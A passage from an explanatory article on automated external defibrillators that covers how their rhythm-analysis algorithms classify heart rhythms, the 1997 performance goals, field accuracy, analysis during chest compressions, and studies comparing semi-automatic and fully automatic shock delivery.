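| Ventricular tachycardia with a uniform shape | Fast, broad, similar complexes | Advises a shock from about 165 a minute if the complexes are very broad, and only at higher rates if they are sharper |
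| Fast rhythm from the upper chambers | Fast, narrow, similar complexes | Advises no shock at any rate |
| Asystole | Waves under 0.1 millivolts | Advises no shock |

The limit of 0.1 millivolts separates asystole from "fine" ventricular fibrillation, whose waves are small. Any such limit produces some errors. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man in cardiac arrest whose upper chambers were fibrillating while his lower chambers hardly beat at all. His AED, which had a limit of 0.08 millivolts, classified the small waves from the upper chambers as fine ventricular fibrillation, and he received a shock that could not help him. Other AEDs use limits of 0.1 to 0.2 millivolts. A higher limit makes this error less likely, but it also leaves more patients with fine ventricular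 fibrillation unshocked.

Other makers combine similar measurements differently. The algorithm in *ECG Analysis Algorithm Accuracy*, from another company's manual, also measures how "wavy" the signal is between beats and how regularly its peaks recur. It advises a shock only after several shockable 3-second segments.

Using a majority vote of repeated analyses adds time and removes fewer errors than one might expect. If one analysis correctly recognised asystole 76.4% of the time and the errors in three analyses were independent, the majority would be right 86% of the time. In *Performance of Heart Rhythm Analysis during Chest Compressions in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Krasteva, Jekova and colleagues tested an algorithm with that accuracy on noisy recordings, and the majority was right only 81.2% of the time. Their three analyses overlapped, and software that misreads a trace once is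 likely to misread it again two seconds later.

### What the device deliberately leaves alone

Philips tuned its algorithm to be aggressive with ventricular fibrillation and cautious with ventricular tachycardia, because some patients with ventricular tachycardia still have a pulse. To set and test the rule, the company collected more than 3,000 ECG segments and had three cardiologists label each one. The cardiologists disagreed most often about whether an AED should shock ventricular tachycardia.

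This caution means that the algorithm misses some shockable rhythms. It recognised 99% of 300 samples of ordinary ("coarse") ventricular fibrillation but only 54% of the fine samples that the cardiologists considered shockable. For kinds of ventricular tachycardia that are not clearly dangerous, it advised a shock in 13 of 55 shockable samples. Philips argues that a couple of minutes of CPR may make a heart in fine fibrillation easier to defibrillate, and that an unstable tachycardia will soon turn into a rhythm the device recognises. Both arguments are reasonable, but the second means that some patients will be shocked only after their rhythm gets worse.

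### The 1997 performance goals

The usual standard for these algorithms is a 1997 American Heart Association statement, which sets a separate goal for each type of rhythm. FDA scientists Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar (2010) explain in *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* that the goals differ because the risks and benefits of a shock depend on the rhythm. The strictest goal is for normal rhythm, which a needless shock could disrupt.

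Philips' *HEARTSTART M5066A*, a table from a defibrillator manual, lists the lower confidence limits for the goals. The last column below gives the results from the company's 2019 note.

| Rhythm | Goal | Lower confidence limit | Philips algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | Sensitivity above 90% | 87% | 99% of 300 |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Sensitivity above 75% | 67% | 78% of 100 |
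| Normal rhythm | Specificity above 99% | 97% | 100% of 300 |
| Asystole | Specificity above 95% | 92% | 100% of 100 |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | Specificity above 95% | 88% | 100% of 450 |

The confidence limits allow for chance in the choice of test recordings. A maker must test at least 200 samples of ventricular fibrillation. If the algorithm recognises 90% of them, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or 2.1 percentage points. Subtracting 1.28 standard errors gives 90% confidence that the true sensitivity is at least about 87%. For ventricular tachycardia the minimum is only 50 samples, which is why the limit falls to 67%.

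The current American standard, AAMI DF80, keeps the 1997 goals for each rhythm. The international standard, IEC 60601-2-4, requires more than 90% sensitivity for coarse ventricular fibrillation, more than 75% for rapid ventricular tachycardia and more than 95% specificity overall. This specificity requirement is looser than the 1997 goal of 99% for normal rhythm.

The goals apply only to recordings free of noise, so an algorithm can meet them without being shown to work on a moving patient. They also set no target for the rhythms that the association called intermediate, such as fine ventricular fibrillation, for which experts disagree about whether a shock helps.

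### How often the advice is right

How far a rescuer can trust the advice depends on the device's sensitivity and specificity and on what share of the people attached to it have a shockable rhythm. The table shows 1,000 analyses at 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, first with 320 shockable rhythms and then with 50.

| | 320 shockable | 50 shockable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct shock advice | 288 | 45 |
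| Shockable rhythms missed | 32 | 5 |
| False shock advice | 34 | about 48 |
| Chance that shock advice is right | 89% | 49% |

In the second case the algorithm is no worse, but more than half of its shock advice is wrong. Attaching the device to everyone who has fainted or feels unwell would produce similar or worse results, so a rescuer first has to check that the person is unresponsive and not breathing normally.

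Higher specificity makes shock advice much more reliable. With the same sensitivity but a specificity of 99%, Krauthamer and colleagues calculated that shock advice would be right 96.4% of the time for adults in a hospital study where 23% had shockable rhythms. For children, 14% of whom had shockable rhythms, the figure was 93.6%. Philips found no false shock advice in its 850 non-shockable samples, which makes a true error rate above about 0.35% unlikely. Even at that rate, the device would wrongly advise a shock in only three or four of the 950 non-shockable analyses in the second column, instead of 48.

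The rescuer's check is still necessary even with a perfect algorithm, because the ECG does not show whether blood is flowing. A person with rapid ventricular tachycardia may be awake and talking. The device would then identify the rhythm correctly but wrongly advise a shock, and only the rescuer could recognize the mistake.

### Recorded rhythms and real arrests

In the 1980s nobody knew whether a machine could replace a person trained to read heart traces. One early test showed that results on recorded rhythms can overstate a device's accuracy in patients. Researchers first ran a new automatic defibrillator on taped rhythms, then gave it to fire fighters who reached cardiac arrests before the paramedics. The device classified ventricular fibrillation correctly in 88% of taped episodes, but in only 52% of analyses in the first 298 patients. For ventricular tachycardia, accuracy fell from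 86% to 22%.

The 52% refers to individual analyses. Because the device analysed each patient repeatedly, it eventually shocked 91 of the 118 patients in ventricular fibrillation, or 77%. The researchers then revised the algorithm and tried it in another 322 patients. It shocked 118 of the 125 in ventricular fibrillation, or 94%, and the first shock came sooner. No patient received an inappropriate shock, but the second phase included only about 200 patients without ventricular fibrillation, so it could not rule out an inappropriate shock rate of about 1%.

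The researchers did not assign patients to the two versions at random, but the gap between 52% and 88% is so wide that it is hard to explain by anything except the tapes. People who compile test recordings tend to choose clear examples. *Reliability of old and new ventricular fibrillation detection algorithms* tested ten detectors on complete public recordings, without selecting the clean stretches, and its results differed from those published earlier for the same methods.

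*Automatic external defibrillators used by emergency medical technicians* (JAMA, 1987) compared AEDs with human readers in a controlled trial. Ambulance technicians treated 116 patients with an AED and 158 with a standard defibrillator, for which they had to read the heart rhythm themselves.

| | AED | Technician with standard defibrillator |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for ventricular fibrillation | 78% | 76% |
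| Specificity for other rhythms | 100% | 95% |
| Average time from switching on to first shock | 1.1 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Patients in ventricular fibrillation who left hospital alive | 28% | 23% |

Only the difference in time was statistically significant. The trial was too small to show whether the AED saved lives, and technicians used the standard machine for another 47 patients who should have had the AED, nearly three in ten of those assigned to it. If those patients were unusual in some way, the comparison is biased. The trial is stronger evidence that the AED read rhythms about as well as trained technicians did and reached the first shock sooner, which was enough to justify giving it to people who could not read a heart trace.

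Recent field results are much better than those of the 1980s. Children are arguably the most difficult patients for an algorithm, because their hearts beat faster and their arrests seldom involve a shockable rhythm. In *Automated external defibrillator*, Menant, Lavignasse and colleagues (2025) studied 349 children whom the Paris Fire Brigade treated between 2010 and 2018. Two emergency physicians and a cardiologist reread the recordings without knowing the patients' outcomes.

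The AEDs recognised 76 of 85 shockable rhythms, a sensitivity of 89.4%, and wrongly advised a shock for 3 of 1,515 non-shockable ones, a specificity of 99.8%. Only about 5% of the rhythms were shockable, as in the second column of the worked example, yet 96% of the shock advice was right. The AEDs found 71 of 73 cases of ventricular fibrillation. They also missed three of six cases of fine fibrillation and four of six of rapid ventricular tachycardia, too few cases to give a meaningful percentage. Some of the missed tachycardias were just below the algorithm's threshold of 150 beats a minute. In the three false alarms, the children had unusually tall waves after each beat, and the software counted each beat twice.

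These figures are close to what another algorithm achieved on recorded children's rhythms in 2001. According to Relias Media's *Accuracy of the Automatic External Defibrillator in Children*, that algorithm had a sensitivity of 96% for ventricular fibrillation and 71% for rapid ventricular tachycardia, and it made no false alarms. Algorithms therefore now seem to perform nearly as well on patients as on recordings when the signal is clean. But Menant and colleagues assessed only 1,600 of their 1,990 recordings, leaving out those with noise or a pacemaker, and noise is the main difference between a real arrest and a recording. Some of the researchers also work for Schiller, which makes the AED.

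Rescuers often cause noise in the signal. Stryker's *Help increase patient outcomes both in and out of the hospital* cites research attributing about a quarter of errors to movement during the analysis, mainly from chest compressions that continued after the prompt to stop. Stryker sells a machine meant to solve this problem.

### The pause for analysis

Chest compressions badly distort the ECG. Rescuers press 100 to 120 times a minute, which adds a strong wave at about two cycles a second, plus faster overtones. Ventricular fibrillation produces waves in much of the same frequency range, so a simple filter would remove part of the heart's signal along with the compressions. A conventional AED therefore prompts rescuers to stop compressions while it analyzes the rhythm.

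The pause for analysis lasts 8 to 20 seconds, according to *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026). International guidelines allow no more than 10 seconds (Schäfer, Witwer and colleagues, 2022, *Einfluss verschiedener automatisierter externer Defibrillatoren auf die Hands-off-Intervalle von Ersthelfern*). AEDs usually repeat the analysis every two minutes, so a 20-second pause each time would leave the patient without compressions for a seventh of the resuscitation. Blood flow to the heart falls sharply within seconds when compressions stop and takes several compressions to recover, so the loss of blood flow is somewhat greater than a seventh.

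Pausing chest compressions for rhythm analysis helps a patient in ventricular fibrillation because the analysis leads to a shock, but a patient in asystole loses compressions without any benefit.

### Why AEDs disappointed in hospitals

This drawback became apparent when hospitals adopted the machines. In the 1980s, doctors at the American Heart Association noticed that hospital patients often waited too long for a shock, and they promoted AEDs so that ward nurses could give one before the resuscitation team arrived. The association's guidelines endorsed the idea in 2000. *Automated external defibrillators in the hospital* (Stewart, 2017) reports that no direct evidence from hospitals existed at the time. Most American hospitals then bought machines with an AED mode.

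In 2010, Chan and colleagues compared survival after 11,695 cardiac arrests at 204 hospitals, with and without AED use. About 82% of the patients had non-shockable rhythms. Of these, 10.4% survived when staff used an AED and 15.4% when they did not. Among patients with shockable rhythms, survival was about the same either way.

This is probably because an AED offers less in a hospital than on a street. A hospital already has manual defibrillators and people who can read a heart trace in a few seconds, often without a long break in compressions. The AED therefore saves little time for patients who need a shock, and it interrupts compressions for the large majority who do not.

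The study was observational, and the association later suggested that hospitals had put AEDs in places the resuscitation team served less well. Stewart replies that the pattern was the same in monitored and unmonitored wards, and that a randomised trial is now practically impossible because few hospitals lack AEDs. He also claims that the machines have probably caused many deaths, but an observational study cannot establish that. Smaller studies had suggested the opposite. After one hospital introduced a training programme and new defibrillators, 10 of 64 patients who received shocks survived, compared with 4 of 176 before, although the training may well explain much of the gain.

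European guidelines took a sensible middle course in 2015. They recommended manual defibrillators where staff can use them and AEDs where staff cannot.

### Analysing the rhythm during compressions

If the software could analyze the heart rhythm during compressions, most of the pause would disappear. Krasteva and colleagues described an early attempt that used only the ECG. Their algorithm averaged the waveform over successive compressions, subtracted that average and examined what was left. It then used six measurements, including the height and uniformity of the waves, to decide whether the rescuer should stop compressions.

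In 2,528 recordings from 596 patients in Paris, the method recognised 89.4% of ventricular fibrillation by majority vote, but it correctly let compressions continue in only 81.2% of asystole. Asystole is the hardest rhythm for the method because the heart contributes almost no signal, so what remains after the subtraction is noise, and irregular noise looks like fibrillation. It is also the most common rhythm in these patients. An AED that wrongly stopped compressions in about one in five asystole analyses would lose much of the benefit of analysing the rhythm during compressions.

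Chest compressions make the heart signal noisy, so machines now on sale analyse it twice. The software first reads the signal during compressions, and if it detects a possible shockable rhythm, it prompts the rescuer for a short pause to confirm it. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) reports how this worked for the Paris Fire Brigade in 285 patients whose first analysis had found a shockable rhythm.

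After the first analysis, the rescuers resume CPR. More than half of patients go back into fibrillation after a successful shock, most of them within a minute, but a conventional AED does not analyze the rhythm again for two minutes. The new algorithm starts checking after one minute, using 16-second analyses during compressions. If it detects fibrillation, it halts compressions for 5 seconds to confirm this and then advises a shock. Otherwise the rescuers continue CPR until the usual check at two minutes.

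During compressions, the algorithm recognised 92.9% of ventricular fibrillation (380 of 409 analyses) and correctly identified 86.5% of asystole and 95.2% of other non-shockable rhythms as needing no shock. The confirmation removed nearly all the false alarms, leaving wrong shock advice in three of 1,465 non-shockable analyses. Needless pauses, typically 10 seconds long, still occurred in 76 of the 271 patients analysed this way. The median time from the return of fibrillation to the next shock fell from 117 seconds to 53.

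de Graaf, Beesems and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the heart rhythm during chest compressions*, tested a different design, called cprINSIGHT, with Amsterdam's police and fire fighters. It also uses the electrical resistance of the chest, which changes with each compression, and it can give advice without any confirmation. In its first step it has three possible answers: shock, no shock or pause needed. By Didon and colleagues' count, it asked for a pause in about 30% of analyses and reached a shock decision during compressions in 90 of 110 cases of ventricular fibrillation. However, 10 of 398 asystole analyses ended in wrong shock advice, compared with none of 535 in Paris. Since such a shock probably costs little beyond the interruption, the Amsterdam design makes a defensible trade. The comparison comes from a competitor, since two of the Paris authors work for Schiller and one holds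 the patents on its algorithm.

No one knows whether analysing the heart rhythm during chest compressions saves lives. *Rhythm analysis during compressions*, by Lukas, Bray and colleagues, updated the evidence review for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), which advises the bodies that write resuscitation guidelines. Earlier reviews had found no studies of patient outcomes. ILCOR's *BLS 2211 Rhythm analysis during compressions ETD* includes one study with data on survival to hospital discharge and none with data on survival with good brain function.

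*Analysis during chest compressions in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest patients, a cross/sectional study* (2024), the main report on the Paris algorithm, compared patients treated in 2022 with others treated in 2017, before the change. Survival did not differ, even after adjustment for age, sex and other factors. This is weak evidence against a benefit. If each minute in fibrillation lowers the chance of survival by about 6%, as the Dutch study of first shocks found, saving one minute would raise survival from perhaps 30% to 32%, and a study would need thousands of patients to detect that difference.

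### Machine learning

Researchers have also trained neural networks to analyse the heart's rhythm during chest compressions, and some of these networks classify the noisy signal directly. *A Convolutional Neural Network Approach for Classifying Cardiac Arrest Rhythms*, a 2026 conference abstract, addresses the harder task of separating organised rhythms with a pulse from those without one.

Lim and colleagues instead trained a network to clean the signal so that an AED's existing algorithm could analyze it. Training required pairs of noisy and clean traces, which cannot be recorded during a real arrest. They created the pairs by adding compression noise to clean ECGs from other people. The noise came from logs of real arrests, recorded during compressions on patients in asystole, when nearly all of the signal is noise. They tested the network on compressions and patients that were not in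 its training data.

Without signal cleaning, the AED's algorithm recognised only 72% of ventricular fibrillation. With one network cleaning the signal, it recognised 94%, but its specificity for normal rhythm was 98.8%, just short of the 1997 goal. The researchers then added a second network and treated cases where the two stages disagreed as undecided. On the remaining cases, sensitivity was 97.5% for ventricular fibrillation and 94.6% for ventricular tachycardia, and specificity was at least 97% for every type of non-shockable rhythm.

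Leaving out the undecided cases makes these results look better than they are. Undecided cases made up only 3.6% of all cases, but 6.7% of ventricular fibrillation cases and 11.3% of ventricular tachycardia cases. Counting them as misses lowers the sensitivities to about 91% and 84%, which would still meet the 1997 goals. In practice, an undecided result would lead to another analysis or a short pause.

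The more serious limit is that the researchers mixed in the noise at a single fixed strength, twice the power of the heart's signal, whereas in a real arrest it varies from moment to moment and comes from several sources. The asystole figure also comes from nine clean recordings, reused with different compressions. Lim and colleagues expect more undecided cases in real arrests and have not yet tested the method on any. The fire fighters' defibrillator of the 1980s also performed well in the laboratory but worse outside it.

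## The shock button: semi-automatic and fully automatic defibrillators compared

Early portable defibrillators that read the heart rhythm also delivered the shock automatically, and the shock button came later. In the early 1970s, the Oregon doctors Arch Diack and Stanley Welborn worked with the engineer Robert Rullman on the Heart-Aid, a defibrillator that could hang on a wall like a fire extinguisher. Marvin Wayne, an emergency physician who used it on patients, describes it in HMP Global Learning Network's *The Forgotten History of the Heart-Aid*.

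One electrode was on a plastic airway that the rescuer pushed into the patient's mouth, and the other was an adhesive pad on the upper abdomen. The airway also tested for consciousness, because a responsive person would gag on it. If a small microphone picked up breathing, it kept the machine from firing. A computer chip then checked the heart's electrical signal between the two electrodes. The rescuer pressed a "go" button at the start, and the machine needed no further input. It made a sound while charging but gave little other warning of the shock.

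The Heart-Aid therefore needed someone to press a button, but before the analysis rather than after it. Designers also abandoned the breath detector because it delayed the shock. The delay probably arose because many people in cardiac arrest still gasp. Without the detector, rescuers had to check for signs of life themselves.

The Cardiac Resuscitator Corporation made several hundred Heart-Aids, but the device never succeeded commercially. Wayne attributes this mainly to the airway, because people did not want to put anything into a stranger's mouth and worried about bites, broken teeth and vomiting.

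Ambulance crews in Brighton, England, tested a device of the same kind, which could also pace a very slow heart. Jaggarao, Heber and colleagues (1982), in *Use of an automated external defibrillator-pacemaker by ambulance staff*, report on 27 patients in cardiac arrest. The crews first used it only on 16 patients they thought were probably beyond saving, and all of them died. They then used it on 11 patients without that restriction, and 5 left hospital alive. Twenty-seven patients are too few to show how often such a machine would shock someone by mistake. Douglas Chamberlain, one of the researchers, later trained staff at London's Victoria Station to use defibrillators, according to the European Resuscitation Council's *Douglas Chamberlain*.

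### Why designers added a button

Wayne says that later devices became semi-automatic because of concerns that a fully automatic machine would shock people unnecessarily. This is one doctor's memory of events decades earlier, but it is plausible, because the Heart-Aid gave a bystander almost no chance to intervene between the machine's decision and the shock.

*Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation* (Hosmans, Maquoi et al., 2008) describes a debate over whether these devices might shock rescuers or bystanders, because the rescuer does not control the timing. It also reports that most AEDs were semi-automatic by then. *Fully automatic external defibrillators in acute care* (Hancock, Roebuck et al., 2006) reports that hospital staff wanted to keep control of the decision to shock.

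The shock button is supposed to keep people clear of the patient, give someone the chance to stop a wrong shock, and leave a person responsible for the treatment. But the rescuer may fail to press it, which cannot happen with a fully automatic device.

### A shock in a moving vehicle

The accident that worried early critics did happen. The 1992 case report *Inappropriate electrical countershocks by an automated external defibrillator* describes a 79-year-old man with a normal heart rhythm and a pulse that could be felt. Rescuers attached a fully automatic defibrillator to him and tried to analyse his rhythm in a moving vehicle.

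The device shocked him twice. The second shock put his heart into ventricular tachycardia, and a third shock restored the normal rhythm. The vehicle's movement had disturbed the signal, and the man's T waves, the rounded waves that follow each beat as the heart muscle recovers, were tall compared with the spikes of the beats. The software misclassified this combination as ventricular fibrillation.

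A button would have given the rescuers a chance to stop each shock. After the first shock, the man probably still had a pulse, and someone checking his wrist might have realised that the machine was wrong. However, the rescuers had already ignored the device's warning not to start an analysis on a patient with a pulse. They seem to have trusted the machine more than their own examination, and might well have pressed the button when prompted. A button would probably have lowered the risk without removing it.

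Noise detection deals more directly with the cause. The Philips algorithm in the previous section, for example, stops the analysis when a disturbance is larger than the heart's signal. The case report itself recommends better training and continuing education. A single case also can't show how often such errors happen, since nobody counted the patients the same device treated correctly.

The third shock complicates the argument, because it corrected the dangerous rhythm that the machine had caused, and nobody had to press a button. With a semi-automatic device, after two shocks that should not have been given, the rescuers would have had to press the button again for one that was needed.

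### What people do with the device's advice

The best evidence on what the button adds comes from the Netherlands. *The contribution of lay rescuers in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, 2018) reports that AED use almost tripled after a text-message system began sending volunteers to cardiac arrests, and that reports of failing AEDs also increased. *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,114 AED recordings from 2012 to 2014 to find out whether the devices or the people using them were at fault.

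The recordings contained 3,310 analyses. The researchers judged whether the advice was correct each time and looked for the reason when an advised shock was not delivered. The AEDs advised 1,091 shocks, 44 of them wrongly, and wrongly advised no shock 26 times. In 59 cases, the AED advised a shock but did not deliver one.

The patients needed 41 of those 59 shocks, a number that is not in the paper's abstract but can be calculated from its other figures. Of 1,073 analyses with a shockable rhythm, 67 did not lead to an AED shock. In 26 of these the device gave the wrong advice, and in the other 41 it correctly advised a shock that nobody gave. The remaining 18 of the 59 undelivered shocks were therefore unneeded.

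| | Patient needed a shock | Patient did not need a shock |
|---|---|---|
| AED advised a shock, and the patient got it | 1,006 | 26 |
| AED advised a shock, but the patient did not get it | 41 | 18 |
| AED advised no shock | 26 | 2,193 |

People withheld 41% of the unneeded shocks that the devices advised (18 of 44), but only 4% of the needed ones (41 of 1,047). Good judgement may not explain this difference, because 28 of the 44 wrong shock advices came from operator errors. If someone was moving the patient or still doing compressions during the analysis, the same activity could have both caused the wrong advice and kept the person from pressing the button.

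Even if good judgement explains all 18 withheld shocks, the benefit was small. Only 2 of about 26 wrong shocks changed the patient's heart rhythm. At that rate, those 18 would probably have changed the rhythm of one or two more patients, and a change of rhythm is not always harmful.

The 41 missed shocks were probably more serious. A patient still in fibrillation typically waits two minutes for the next analysis, and the researchers' counts do not show how many got a shock then. In some cases an ambulance crew may have arrived and used its own defibrillator.

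### How many errors a fully automatic device would remove

Zijlstra and colleagues conclude that fully automatic AEDs may prevent the majority of the errors. Their breakdown of the 59 undelivered shocks supports a narrower claim:

- In 33 cases, the operator failed to deliver the shock. A fully automatic device would have delivered most of these.
- In 17 cases, someone removed the AED. A device that is no longer attached cannot shock, whether or not it has a button.
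- In 8 cases, the operator pressed the "off" button. A fully automatic device might have prevented some of these, if the person was looking for the shock button.
- One case had another cause.

So a fully automatic device would have prevented 33 of the 59 errors (56%), and perhaps a few more. The researchers also counted 44 times when a shock was wrongly advised and 26 when it was wrongly not advised, for a total of 129 errors in 3,310 analyses, which matches their overall rate of 4%. Removing the button would have prevented about a quarter of these errors.

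A fully automatic device would also have delivered some unneeded shocks. If the 33 cases split in the same proportion as all 59, about 23 of the shocks would have been needed and 10 unneeded. The trade-off still looks favourable, because in a patient already in cardiac arrest a needed shock does far more good than an unneeded one does harm. In a patient who has a pulse, as in the 1992 case, the harm outweighs the benefit.

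An older study, *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001), found a higher rate of operator error. It covers 3,448 rhythms that AEDs recorded in Boston between 1995 and 1997. A paramedic and a doctor independently reread each one. Patients wrongly got a shock only twice, but 130 shockable rhythms went without one. The researchers attributed 55 of these missed shocks to the device and 70 to the operator, and could not classify 5.

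AEDs and their operators together shocked 81.0% of the shockable rhythms, which implies about 684 such rhythms. Operator errors therefore prevented roughly one needed shock in ten, and without them about 91% of the rhythms would have been shocked. That is an upper limit on what a fully automatic device would have achieved, because some of the errors may not have involved the button. The researchers do not say how many did.

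Neither study compared the two kinds of device directly. Both show that, in real cardiac arrests, AED users fail to give needed shocks much more often than the devices give unneeded ones.

### Whether the button keeps people clear

The button lets the rescuer decide when to give the shock. According to St John's *whats the difference between a semi or fully automatic*, a page from New Zealand's ambulance service, this gives people time to stand back. The rescuer can look around, tell everyone to let go and press only once they have. A fully automatic device relies on spoken warnings and a fixed delay.

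Manikin studies began to compare the two kinds of defibrillator in 2005. Monsieurs, Vogels and colleagues tested untrained nursing students (*A study comparing the usability of fully automatic versus semi-automatic defibrillation*, 2005), and Beckers, Fries and colleagues tested 236 first-year medical students in Aachen, Germany (*Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, 2005).

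Beckers and colleagues randomly assigned 118 students to each mode of the same training device, which gave no real shock. On their first attempt, without instruction, 92.4% of students using the semi-automatic mode and 95.8% of those using the automatic mode delivered a shock safely. The difference of four students could easily be due to chance. The result suggests that the shock button gave no large advantage, though each student was alone with the manikin and had nobody else to keep clear.

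Hosmans and colleagues made the test harder by adding a bystander who was touching the victim's upper arm. They randomly assigned 176 laypeople to a fully automatic or a semi-automatic version of the same AED, filmed them, and counted a person as unsafe if they touched the victim during the shock. They could analyse 150 of the participants.

| Who was clear of the victim | Fully automatic (68 people) | Semi-automatic (82 people) |
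|---|---|---|
| The bystander | 37% | 23% |
| Both the rescuer and the bystander | 34% | 18% |

The difference for the bystander alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but the difference for both people was (p = 0.03). About 65% of rescuers were clear of the victim themselves, with no difference between the devices. Even when participants controlled the timing, they gave 82% of the shocks while somebody was touching the victim.

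Hosmans and colleagues suggest that the fully automatic device gave additional instructions, and that people using the semi-automatic one interacted less with the bystander. The second explanation is plausible, because someone waiting for a prompt and searching for a button is looking at the machine rather than the other person.

The researchers excluded 26 participants, 11 for technical problems and 15 for violating the protocol. If the two groups started out the same size, the fully automatic group lost 20 people and the semi-automatic group lost 6. Losses that uneven can bias a comparison, especially if those who violated the protocol were also the most careless. It is also unclear whether people would keep hold of someone who was really about to receive a shock. The trial therefore gives only modest evidence that the fully automatic device is safer, but good reason to doubt that a button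 makes people stand clear.

The danger to rescuers appears to be small. The 2015 guidelines of the European Resuscitation Council cite a review that found only eight papers, which reported 29 adverse events connected with defibrillation. The causes included misuse, faulty devices and accidental discharges during training or maintenance. The guidelines describe injury to a rescuer as extremely rare, but still advise against touching the patient during a shock, partly because ordinary surgical gloves do not protect well enough.

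Published cases surely undercount the real ones, since few people write up minor effects such as a tingling arm. But if bystanders in real arrests touched the patient nearly as often as in the manikin trial, and such contact were often dangerous, many more injuries would probably have been reported. The adhesive pads, which the Heart-Aid helped to introduce, may have protected rescuers more than the button did, because with pads nobody has to hold an electrode against the patient's chest.

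### Whether the button saves or costs time

If people hesitate before they press the button, a fully automatic device should deliver the shock sooner. Two studies that measured this got opposite results.

| Study | When the clock started | Fully automatic | Semi-automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In-Field Comparison between Fully Automatic and Semi-Automatic Defibrillators*, real arrests | Correct placement of the pads | 16.6 seconds | 44.3 seconds |
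| Beckers and colleagues, manikin, no instruction | Start of the scenario | 85.2 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Beckers and colleagues, manikin, after a short lecture | Start of the scenario | 59.6 seconds | 55.0 seconds |

*In-Field Comparison between Fully Automatic and Semi-Automatic Defibrillators* (1991) compared ambulance programmes in two neighbouring communities. Technicians in one used fully automatic devices, and those in the other used semi-automatic ones. The programmes had similar response times, and their patients were similar in age, sex, the share of witnessed arrests and the share found in ventricular fibrillation. Of the patients treated with the fully automatic device, 26% left hospital alive, compared with none of those treated with the semi-automatic device (p = 0.04).

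The time saved is too short to explain that difference in survival. If each extra minute lowered the chance of survival by 6%, as in the Dutch data, a delay of 28 seconds would reduce a survival rate of 26% to about 25%. Even if survival fell by 10 percentage points a minute, the rate would drop only to about 21%. Either the communities also differed in some other way, such as the quality of CPR or hospital care, or the result was largely luck. A p-value of 0.04 for a gap as wide as 26% to 0% also indicates that there were few patients.

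The difference in time to the shock is more believable, though the shock button may not be the only cause. The two communities used different devices, and the analysis may have taken longer on one of them. Operators of many semi-automatic machines of that period also had to press a separate button to start the analysis. The fully automatic devices were faster but recognised ventricular fibrillation less often.

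Beckers and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using one device in two modes. The analysis took 10 seconds in both. The semi-automatic mode was ready to shock 18 seconds after the analysis began, and the automatic mode shocked at 21 seconds, so a student who pressed the button at once could deliver the shock three seconds sooner than the automatic mode.

Students with a shock button were 7.7 seconds faster on the first attempt and 4.6 seconds faster on the second, so the built-in delay explains only part of the gap. The researchers suspect that the voice prompts also contributed. The lecture and the practice from the first attempt made more difference than the button, shortening the average time across both groups by about 24 seconds.

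The participants were first-year medical students, who are young and probably keener to act than most passers-by, and 28 of them already had some medical training. The test used a manikin, so no life was at stake, and it could not measure hesitation in a real emergency, which may be far longer.

The test did reveal a new kind of failure with the automatic device. At the second attempt, every student with a semi-automatic device delivered a shock, but three of the 118 with the automatic one did not, because its prompts confused them and they turned it off while trying to press a shock button. The average time to deliver a shock was under a minute, but the slowest student who succeeded took 95 seconds. Beckers and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that all the laypeople they tested could deliver a shock in under a minute.

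These delays can be set against the missed shocks in the Dutch recordings. At a 6% loss per minute, the three-second delay lowers a patient's chance of survival by about 0.3%. On the estimate above, operators failed to deliver about 23 of 1,047 needed shocks, or 2.2%, that a fully automatic device would have given. The cost of each one depends on what happened next:

- If the patient got a shock at the next analysis two minutes later, each failure lowered the chance of survival by about 12%. Spread over all patients, this is a loss of 0.26%, about the same as the three-second delay.
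- If the patient never got the shock, each failure removed nearly the whole chance of survival. Spread over all patients, the loss is about 2%.

A fully automatic device would therefore result in between 0% and about 2% more survivors. This is a rough estimate, because it counts analyses instead of patients and applies a rate measured over minutes to a delay of a few seconds. If the automatic mode slows people by five to eight seconds, as in Aachen, the lower end of that range becomes a small loss.

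The result also depends on who is using the device. A trained responder who presses the button as soon as it lights up can restart compressions a little earlier with a semi-automatic device, which St John gives as an advantage. Removing the button helps in the few cases where the user freezes, misunderstands the prompt or cannot find the button.

### Responsibility and reassurance

The button can also leave a person responsible for the shock, but on a public AED this responsibility is limited. Without a heart trace to read, the rescuer can overrule the device only on signs of life, such as breathing or movement. Hulleman and colleagues describe a case in which an AED mistook a man's atrial fibrillation for ventricular fibrillation. He was in cardiac arrest, so a rescuer with a button would have had no reason to doubt the advice to shock.

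Doctors and nurses who can read a heart trace may want to decide for themselves whether to give a shock. Hancock and colleagues interviewed 43 nurses and four physicians in a British hospital before and after a 2004 trial of fully automatic defibrillators in a coronary care unit and a cardiology ward. Staff limited their use of the devices because they wanted to control that decision, worried about safety and lacked confidence in the technology. They also worried about the psychological effect on patients.

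This was one small study, and its interviews could explain people's reasons but couldn't show what happened to patients. It does identify a practical drawback of removing the button, which is that a device can't help patients if staff won't use it, however quickly it can deliver a shock. The staff also had good reasons to be reluctant, because they could already defibrillate by hand and many heart patients on such wards are awake, so a mistaken shock would hurt.

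Sellers of semi-automatic devices make a different argument for lay rescuers. St John Ambulance's *Semi vs fully automatic Defibrillator*, a page from the British first-aid charity's shop, says that having to press the button adds a negligible second and can reassure nervous rescuers who fear shocking someone by accident. The delay is negligible when the rescuer presses within a second, but the Dutch figures show that some people never press the button.

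It is less clear that a button reassures people. Beckers and colleagues argue instead that a fully automatic device relieves a layperson of a decision in an unfamiliar and stressful situation. Both effects are plausible and may apply to different people. None of the students in Aachen refused to use either device or seemed apprehensive, but they knew the victim was a manikin.

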